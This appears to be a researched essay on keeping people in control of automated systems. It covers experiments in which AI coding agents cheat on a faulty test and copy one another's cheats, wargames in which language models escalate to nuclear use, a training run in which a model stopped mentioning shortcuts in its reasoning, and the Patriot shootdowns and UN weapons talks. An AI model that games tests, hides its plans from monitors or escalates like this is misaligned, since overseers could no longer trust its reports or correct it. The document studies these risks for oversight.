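Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' buying and price changes was the same during the 2010 Flash Crash as on the three days before. An observer could therefore have forecast how each of these firms would react to prices and still have failed to foresee the crash.

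### Agents that copy cheating

AI agents that work in teams can also pick up behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. This total counts an agent once for each round it worked.

Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code for specific test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if its program was written to give the wrong answer the faulty test required. In teams, agents could open a file containing their teammates' latest programs. In most experiments, software marked each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

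When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% in live teams once the file contained an accepted cheat. Each main result depends on a particular comparison.

| Condition | Agents that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted cheat in a live team's file | 94% | 4% when the file held only honest work |
| One accepted cheat planted in the file | 96% | 44% with none |
| Accepted cheat, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | 96% without that line |
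| New problem in the same conversation, after an accepted cheat | 70% | 32% when the first file had been empty |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256 | 44% | 2% with none |

The live teams produced their own cheats, so part of the gap between 94% and 4% may come from problems on which cheating was especially tempting. The planted cheats avoid this difficulty because Vaid decided which agents would see them. The effect of planted cheats is still large, but the baseline cheating rate is 44%, well above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced most of the difference between these two rates to one added sentence, in which agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated without having seen anyone else do it.

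Most agents copied a cheat even when the software had marked it rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the programs and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated too. An agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that every honest program fails. Vaid did not test the obvious remedy of removing rejected cheats from the file.

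In the twelve networks, each agent saw the programs of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds. Warnings worked much less well when the cheat had been labelled as accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

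About 80% of the agents used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the exact figures may not apply to others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a model's maker is not a reliable guide to its behaviour, because Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work is unclear. Still, a company that tested Luna alone would have expected about one cheat in fourteen attempts, when in a team it could have had more than thirteen in fourteen.

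### Language models as opposing states

Researchers also study interaction by having language models play the leaders of hostile countries. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. When the models set their own goals, they avoided war over several turns, despite some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and the two sides avoided war again. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

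League and Dawson suggest that a game's goals cause escalation more than the models' character does. They ran each version of the game only a few times and admit that they can't separate the two explanations. Their players also wrote their own moves, while players in earlier studies chose from a list.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports on 21 games, with 329 turns in total, played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

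| Share of games in which the model reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of the game against its own copy, so one game changes its percentage by about seven points. GPT-5.2's 14% comes from two games, and in both an accident turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

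The results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Its opponents expected it to stay restrained because it had been so far. On the final turn of one game, Gemini forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully isolate their effect. But anyone who had judged GPT-5.2 only by its games without a deadline would also have wrongly expected restraint in the games with one.

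Payne played most combinations of models and scenario only once, so we learn little about how much the results would vary if a game were repeated. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how much answers to single questions vary. The researchers asked eight models for advice in 76 escalation scenarios, with different countries in the leading role, and put every question five times with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but no model chose to use them in more than 1.9%.

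That is far below the rates in Payne's games, and repetition could explain part of the gap. A player with an independent 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 26% of games of average length. The rest of the gap may come from the opponent's moves, the deadlines, the larger menu of options or the different models. Nobody has run an experiment to separate these causes.

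*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that an earlier set of games, from 2024 by Rivera and colleagues, also produced escalation that was sometimes sudden and hard to predict, though peaceful actions were more common.

There are good reasons not to read these percentages as forecasts of war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen and colleagues note, so a model would influence those decisions mainly through the analysis and options it gives people. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, a paper on AI in wargames, adds that when language models both play and judge the results of moves, they determine what happens in the simulated world as well as what a player attempts. Matlin would use open-ended games to find weaknesses in AI advisers, but would not let them inform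 policy without a documented case that this is safe. The games do show that a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence of restraint when another player, a goal or a deadline changes.

### When unpredictable drones make a dependable swarm

Interaction can also make a group more reliable. In the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, Daniel Trusilo argues that individual drones in a swarm may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable.

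The two drones that kept meeting in a passage are a simple example. If each waits for a random time between one and ten seconds, nobody can say which will go first, but one of them will almost certainly get to a wider spot before the other returns. Randomness also spreads a search. Ten drones with the same fixed rule may all turn left at the first fork, while ten that choose at random will almost always explore both sides. If each drone has an independent 40% chance of finding the missing caver, the chance that at least one succeeds is

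$$1 - 0.6^{10} \approx 99.4\%$$

Trusilo adds that an unpredictable swarm is harder to defend against. Suppose a defender can guard only one of four approaches. Ten drones that always use the same approach will all get through or all be stopped. If each drone chooses at random, the chance that all ten meet the defender is about one in a million.

These calculations assume that the drones fail independently, but a shared fault, such as a heat camera that doesn't work in damp air, could stop all ten. Dependable results for the group also don't protect a person under one of the drones. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the peace organisation PAX, lists cooperating weapons among the developments that make it harder for a user to know where and when an attack will take place. An operator can keep some of the advantage by letting each drone choose at random only among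 routes the operator has already checked.

### Pauses, limits, joint tests and agreements

An automatic pause can break a feedback loop before anyone understands it. Its designers have to choose what triggers it, how long it lasts and what it covers. A pause in one place may leave connected places running, as happened in the 2010 flash crash. Soon after the crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far. Pauses suit markets because a trader loses little by waiting five seconds, but pausing drones in the air requires somewhere safe for them to land.

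Limiting how fast machines act gives people time to intervene, and limiting the number of machines reduces the possible combinations. An airline could start with three agents that share a file and allow each to act on another's work only once an hour. Limits on the result are often easier to apply. A maximum price of $200 would have stopped the fly book's price from rising further in the third round, and the mutual fund could have set its program to stop selling below a certain price.

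Joint testing means running the machines together, with other operators' machines if possible, and planting faults to see whether they spread. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during tests. A team could plant one cheat that was accepted, one that was rejected and one false warning, then count how many agents follow each. In real use, Vaid suggests accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. Joint tests cover only the mix of machines that took part. Ten operators form 45 pairs, and a software update by one operator affects nine of those pairs.

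Operators can agree on how their machines will behave when they meet. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Two rescue teams in the same cave could agree that the drone nearer the exit always gives way, and that each team will tell the other before changing its software. Such agreements are harder between rivals. Booksellers who fixed a price together might break competition law, so it would be better for Amazon to set a price ceiling. Hostile states have no authority above them to set a rule, and each would want a way to check that the other's machines follow the one they agreed on.

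## Keeping a person in control when the next action is unknown

Pauses and speed limits give people time to intervene, but don't ensure that they succeed. A pilot watching the cave drone on a screen has to notice what it is doing, understand where that will lead, decide whether to stop it, and send a command that works, all before it causes harm. If each of these four steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, the pilot stops the drone in only about 66% of cases.

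### A time budget

The four steps also have to fit into the time available:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{command}} < T$$

Here $T$ is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm, and $t_{\text{command}}$ includes the time the machine takes to respond.

Suppose the drone is flying towards a caver at 3 metres per second. The pilot takes one second to notice, two to understand and one to decide, and the radio adds 0.2 seconds. The drone covers 12.6 metres in that time and another 1.5 metres while braking, so the pilot can prevent the collision only if the danger is visible from at least 14.1 metres away. An on-board monitor with a delay of 0.2 seconds needs 2.1 metres. At half the speed, the pilot needs about 6.7 metres. Once the drone has passed the first bend, rock blocks the signal and no command will reach it.

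Unpredictable behaviour makes it harder for a pilot to intervene in time, for two reasons. First, a pilot who expects a left turn recognises a right turn as a mistake almost at once, but a pilot with no expectation has to work out whether the turn matters. Second, there may be no early sign of the mistake, which shortens the time available, $T$. Reaction times measured when pilots know a fault is coming will therefore be too short. Teams should also plan for slow reactions, not just average ones, because a pilot who usually needs four seconds but sometimes needs ten will sometimes be too late.

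### Checking one action in five

Software agents can take more actions than a supervisor has time to check, even when no single action is urgent. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. The person can check 120 an hour, or one in five. If the person picks them at random, a harmful action has an 80% chance of going unchecked, and the chance that three harmful actions all go unchecked is 51%.

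Checking all 600 actions an hour would take five people working without a break. If the agent instead waited for one person to approve each action, it would complete only 120 an hour. It is usually better to divide the actions by what they can do. If 480 of the 600 only read files and the other 120 send, pay or delete something, one person can check all 120 before they take effect. This works only if reading is harmless, which it may not be if a file contains an attacker's hidden instructions.

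A separate program could instead rank the actions by risk, so that the person checks only the top fifth. The person then depends on how well the program detects risky actions, and an action that could cause a kind of harm nobody thought of may rank near the bottom.

Even a careful reviewer will make mistakes at this rate. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe an inspection system that judges 95% of images correctly. If an item needs thirty images, the system has a 78.5% chance of getting at least one wrong. By the same calculation, a person who judges 99% of actions correctly has a 70% chance of making at least one mistake in any hour.

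### Attention, practice and trust

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why watching an automatic system is so hard. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where computers had taken over routine control and operators had to step in when something went wrong. Her central point was that automation removes the easy parts of a job and can make the remaining parts harder.

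The first difficulty is keeping the person's attention. Experiments from around 1950 found that even highly motivated people start missing things after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

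Operators also lose skills they don't use. After months of monitoring, an experienced operator may no longer be good at controlling the plant by hand, but will have to take over just when it is behaving abnormally. If the rescue team flies its drone fifty times a year and a pilot has to take control once in 500 flights, the team will face a real emergency about once every ten years. Simulators help, but as Bainbridge notes, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She recommends teaching operators general problem-solving strategies and, where possible, giving them a short period of manual control in each shift.

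A person who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. An automatic system can make the problem worse by compensating for a fault until it no longer can, so the first visible sign of the fault appears very late. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

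The last difficulty is that supervisors come to trust the machine. An employer installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. Suppose the machine and the supervisor each choose between the same two answers, the machine is right 99.9% of the time, the supervisor alone would be right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine will be right about 98% of the time. A supervisor who learns this from experience will sensibly stop objecting, and will then miss the rare case in which the machine is wrong.

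With these numbers, the supervisor should still overrule such a machine whenever wrongly accepting its decision would do more than about 53 times as much harm as needlessly overruling it. For an airline refund, the two harms seldom differ that much. Stopping a drone near an injured caver delays it by a few seconds, so a pilot with any serious doubt should stop it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

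All of these difficulties affected crews of the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting a friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, urged caution about the automatic mode in 1992.

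On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. Its criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The investigators thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

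A friendly aircraft normally answers a coded electronic query. The Tornado did not answer because its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The missile battery could not use a second, unencrypted type of query because it didn't have the codes.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, far longer than the drone pilot had in the example above. They noticed the symbol on their screen, made a decision, and gave a command that worked, but they misunderstood the situation. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the air traffic. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited,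 the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A separate US investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then left the system in automatic mode but put launchers on standby as a check, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference later produced a false radar track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, expecting this only to prepare them for a possible shot. Because the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Using its own seeker, the missile found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing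 the pilot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department on science and technology, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. It reported that friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights and that Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The system shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,500 flights, but because there were so few real targets, those two made up 18% of the eleven US engagements. Crews who knew only that the system was almost always right about aircraft could easily have overestimated how far to trust its signals to fire. The board thought a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

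### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had authority over the Patriot units, stopped them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can get permission. The order effectively took the Patriots out of use, but luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

Engineers later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which prevents an engagement until an operator explicitly consents to it. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, explains that Weapon Safe has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. The operator now has to approve a particular shot, whereas the officer in the second incident approved one unintentionally by changing a launcher's state.

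The British inquiry also led to changes on the aircraft's side. The commander who reviewed it recommended that every crew test its aircraft's identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warnings cover every kind of failure in that equipment. These measures make the machine's decision easier to predict, because a pilot who knows the equipment has failed can follow the procedure for flying without it.

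Training changed less than Hawley wanted. Crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications, but by 2017 the Army had not made the training much longer and still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. In tests of new software, similar mistakes still occurred, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

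He and his colleagues criticised designers for automating every function they could and leaving operators to monitor the result, and did not put most of the blame on the crews. The US Navy reached a similar view of its own equipment after the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017. Its review, quoted in *Machine Failing* (2024), found that designers tended to add automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

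### Approving, watching and setting limits

Weapon Safe replaced one form of supervision with another. A person can supervise a machine by approving each action, by watching it and stopping it if necessary, or by setting limits in advance and then leaving it alone. Each form relies on a different kind of predictability.

| Form of supervision | What the person must be able to predict | Common ways to fail |
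|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The effects of the proposed action | Too many requests, or steps that are harmful only in combination |
| Watching with power to stop | The machine's next few actions, early enough to stop them | Fast actions, lapses of attention, or a lost signal |
| Setting limits in advance | The effects of anything the machine may do within the limits, and whether the limits will hold | Conditions that change after the machine has started |

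When a machine needs a person's approval before it acts, the person doesn't have to guess what it will do next, so operational predictability matters little. It is much more important that the person can predict the effects of the proposed action. An airline employee can check a proposed $180 refund against the booking and the policy. But a database manager who sees fifty lines of code may have no idea what they will delete, and approving them then gives the manager little control.

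Watching requires more operational predictability than the other two forms because the person has to recognise what a sequence of actions will lead to before it happens. It suits a slow machine whose behaviour the person knows well. It also requires technical predictability from the stop command, which has to work as well in a real emergency as it did in the test. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking at her phone and did not brake in time, although the brake worked.

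Setting limits on a machine lets people judge its possible effects in advance, when nobody is in a hurry. A rescue team doesn't need to predict a drone's route if the team knows that the passage is empty, a cage covers the rotors and the battery will last twenty minutes. But the team must consider every effect the drone could have in that passage during those twenty minutes, and the drone must stay within the limits as reliably as it did in trials. If a second team enters from the other side after ten minutes, the original judgement no longer applies.

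Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast from the campaign group Article 36, argue that people who cannot usefully predict what a weapon will do cannot claim to control it. They don't expect users to read its code, but they think a user should be able to explain, before switching it on, which outside conditions will make it apply force. Minor accepts that recall and self-destruct features can be useful, but worries that enthusiasm for them distracts people from deciding what a user needs to understand. The cave drone supports her point, because it will soon be out of radio range and a recall button can't replace understanding how it behaves.

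The three forms work best together. An airline could limit its agent to refunds of up to $200, require an employee to approve larger ones, and have someone check the day's totals for anything odd. The employee would then have few enough requests to read each one properly.

### Written reasoning as a warning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent writes that it could make a test pass by editing the test file, a supervisor has a chance to stop it before it does. The first sign of trouble comes earlier, which makes $T$ longer. At 600 actions an hour the agent acts every six seconds, so in practice another program has to read the reasoning and hold suspicious actions for a person to review.

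An agent's written reasoning can warn a person only if it mentions what the agent is about to do. Training can damage this warning sign. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or getting a good grade without really doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and the second may be easier to learn.

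During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, and the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. A supervisor who searched the reasoning for shortcut-related terms would have thought the problem had more than halved, when it had probably grown.

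Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start and the number also grew by 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, but the reasoning would still have revealed nearly two thirds of them. An explicit plan to cheat is therefore a good reason to stop an agent, but an innocent-looking plan is only weak evidence that it won't cheat.

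The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

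A model might also hide its plans without such training, if it can control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, found that leading models had little of this ability. But Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has a lot of it, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because OpenAI's test did not yet exist. OpenAI has since found more of this ability in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor. A supervisor who relies on written reasoning should therefore repeat the test for each new model.

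Some reasoning may never appear in writing. In September 2026 The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which a model runs the same layers of its network several times before producing the next piece of text. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts* (2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety research group Redwood Research, who did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models but feared that repeating the layers many more times would make monitoring impossible.

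吕 reports in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the longest chain of sequential calculations in leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra probably still has to write down much of any long plan. Pachocki also conceded that monitoring written reasoning is fragile and getting harder, though he did not blame the design of the models. OpenAI planned extra monitoring for Astra.

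### When a supervisor creates false security

A human supervisor can make a system more dangerous if others rely on the supervisor's checks and those checks don't work. Suppose an airline limits its agent's refunds to $200, then hires someone to approve every refund and removes the limit. If that person approves requests without reading them, a single mistake can now cost thousands. Stadelmann and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, argue that meaningful control requires more than a person's presence or a formal right of veto. Hawley found that developers of air defence systems would confidently report "positive human control" when they had little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

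Companies also have reasons to keep a human supervisor that are unrelated to whether the supervisor can intervene. Bainbridge noted that the public will not accept some high-risk systems without a human component. A company that wants its product accepted may therefore be satisfied with a supervisor who only reassures people.

The best reply to this objection is that supervision works when the limits are tight and there is plenty of time. Bainbridge thought a person could reasonably shut down a plant by hand if it could safely wait a few minutes for a diagnosis. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

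Designers can often build in time for a person to review an action. The airline could hold refunds above $200 for a day before paying them. If there are fifty a day and each takes five minutes to check, one employee can check them all in a little over four hours. The agent can still propose something nobody expected, but the employee has a day to notice it before the bank moves any money.

The airline should then test the employee's work as well as the agent's. It could add incorrect refunds to the queue and count how many the employee stops. Even if the employee stops all of sixty, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it, so the airline should tell employees about the planted cases and keep them few. A little distrust may be useful, though. Hawley wants crews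 to learn from experience when to trust a system and when to check it more closely.

Supervision can also be too close. Hawley gives the example of many ballistic missiles arriving at once, which may overwhelm operators who insist on judging each one. He supports a high level of automation in that case, despite the failures of 2003. The commander then has to exercise control earlier, by deciding where and when to allow the automatic mode and by keeping friendly aircraft out of the area.

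## Deciding whether a weapon's effects can be anticipated well enough

A commander who allows an air defence battery to fire automatically must decide beforehand where, when and at what it may fire. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to that decision as it does to any other decision to attack. To obey several of its rules, the commander needs a fair idea of what the weapon will hit and who will be nearby, though the law doesn't require the commander to foresee everything the weapon will do.

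### What an attacker has to know before a strike

Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, so they must distinguish these from civilians and civilian property. They must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and choosing a weapon that puts fewer civilians in danger.

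Because the rule uses the words "expected" and "anticipate", applying it is partly forecasting. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate says the legal standard is forward-looking but does not require perfect prediction. An attacker who made a sound forecast from good information has not broken the rule just because events turned out worse than expected.

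A soldier who fires at a particular truck can forecast the effects of that attack, but the user of an autonomous weapon may know only that it will attack some truck of a certain type, somewhere in a valley, in the next three hours.

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks. The attacker has to gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether a kind of object is a lawful target, and confirm that the object about to be hit is of that kind. For example, even if mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, the attacker still has to confirm that the vehicle a sensor has detected is a launcher and not a civilian van.

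Sari's example is Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, listens for radar signals and compares them with a stored library of hostile air defence radars. It dives on a match, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People decided in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets, built the library and set how close a match must be, but the drone makes the final check after launch.

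Lawyers disagree about whether that is acceptable. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that only humans can judge whether an attack is lawful. By Sari's account, it concludes that when users activate the weapon, they must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it operates. Sari objects that nobody can verify a target the weapon hasn't selected yet. He would let a machine do part of the verification if its operator can anticipate how it will do so and account for the result afterwards.

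Under the ICRC's view, the user has to predict what the weapon could strike and what would surround it. Under Sari's, the user also has to predict how well the weapon's own checks will work. But his solution doesn't extend easily to weighing civilian harm, a task he accepts is widely thought to be beyond current systems. A designer could make the weapon break off whenever a strike might harm any civilian or damage civilian property, but it would often return without having attacked anything.

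### The wording in the UN talks

In 2021 the ICRC called on states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on the rest.

States discuss such proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. From 2024 a group of government experts worked on a draft called the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits the use of autonomous weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". A user can therefore break the rule with a weapon that would be lawful elsewhere. The rule sets no threshold of its own, because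 it relies on what the law already requires.

The December text dropped an earlier paragraph that also required states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch asked for the paragraph to be restored because it considered these qualities essential to meaningful human control. The December text still required that users be able to "adequately" anticipate and control the effects, so the deletion mainly removed the requirement that people be able to explain what a weapon did and trace how it came to do it.

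The June 2026 version used the four adjectives again, but applied them to the weapon's functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. This requirement is weaker in one respect, because a weapon can function as its users predict and still have effects they did not foresee. In the draft report of July 2026, paragraph 32 contained the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate, and paragraph 39(c) required the weapon's functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep both paragraphs, saying that together they put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice.

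The experts held the last session of their 2024–2026 mandate from 31 August to 4 September. According to United Nations transcripts, several delegations questioned what standard the paragraph set, and Singapore, France and Australia then asked to add "adequately" or "sufficiently" before the adjectives. Britain's delegate pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms with no distinct legal meaning.

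On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revision. He told delegates that he had kept paragraph 39 and tried to clarify it because it mattered greatly to many of them, although others did not regard its terms as agreed legal language. The new draft kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". Chile and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots objected, according to another United Nations transcript. The ban in paragraph 32 remained, but the United States repeated its technical concerns about the wording, Russia wanted to add to it, and the chair set it aside for more discussion.

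The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch said the report contains prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risk, underpinned by a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. This summary is vaguer than the drafts. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. A lawyer who wants to rely on the UN wording should therefore quote the adopted report rather than one of the better-known drafts. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

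Even the adopted report is not law. Türkiye stated for the record that it joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations.

On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree to negotiate a new binding treaty, Jurist reports, because major military powers including the United States and Russia opposed it. They gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. For now, someone reviewing an autonomous weapon has to work from the existing law of armed conflict and national policy.

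### What each control measure makes easier to predict

The December text lists practical measures for keeping a weapon's effects within what its users foresaw. Each measure reduces a different kind of uncertainty.

| Measure | Uncertainty it reduces | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the types of target | Whether the object struck will be a lawful target | Something harmless looks like a target to the sensor |
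| Limiting the duration | How much the surroundings change after launch | A bus arrives in the first minute |
| Limiting the area | What the weapon will come across | Civilians are already inside the area |
| Limiting the number of engagements | How often the weapon can repeat a mistake | The first strike is the mistake |
| Preventing the machine from significantly changing its mission parameters | Whether people approved the mission it is carrying out | The approved parameters were wrong |
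| Deactivation or self-destruction | How long a faulty weapon stays dangerous | It strikes before anyone notices the fault |

How long a target remains a military objective depends on its type. A tank is a military objective by nature and will still be one tomorrow, whereas a civilian bus becomes one while it carries troops but may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon finds it. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, a restriction the July draft had dropped.

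Limiting how many times a weapon may attack before people review the results can reduce the harm from an error, though it doesn't make any particular strike easier to predict. Suppose somebody has entered a civilian weather radar in the target library by mistake. A system that may attack eight times before a review could destroy eight weather stations. If it may attack only once, people have a chance to find the error after the first strike.

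The rule on mission parameters allows a weapon to make some choices of its own. Türkiye said it read the rule as permitting navigation and self-protection within parameters authorised by a person. That reading is reasonable, because a weapon that picks its own route inside a fixed area can still have foreseeable effects. The effects are harder to foresee if the weapon learns during the mission to accept weaker radar matches, because it was tested and approved at the stricter setting. The December text prohibits only "significant" changes, so someone has to decide in advance for which settings a change would be significant.

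Under the text, the last measure can be met by either a way to deactivate the weapon in time or a mechanism by which it disables or destroys itself. A stop command is more flexible because an operator can send it when something unexpected happens, such as a school bus entering the area, but the enemy may jam it. A timer that disables the weapon needs no radio link, but it can't respond to such events.

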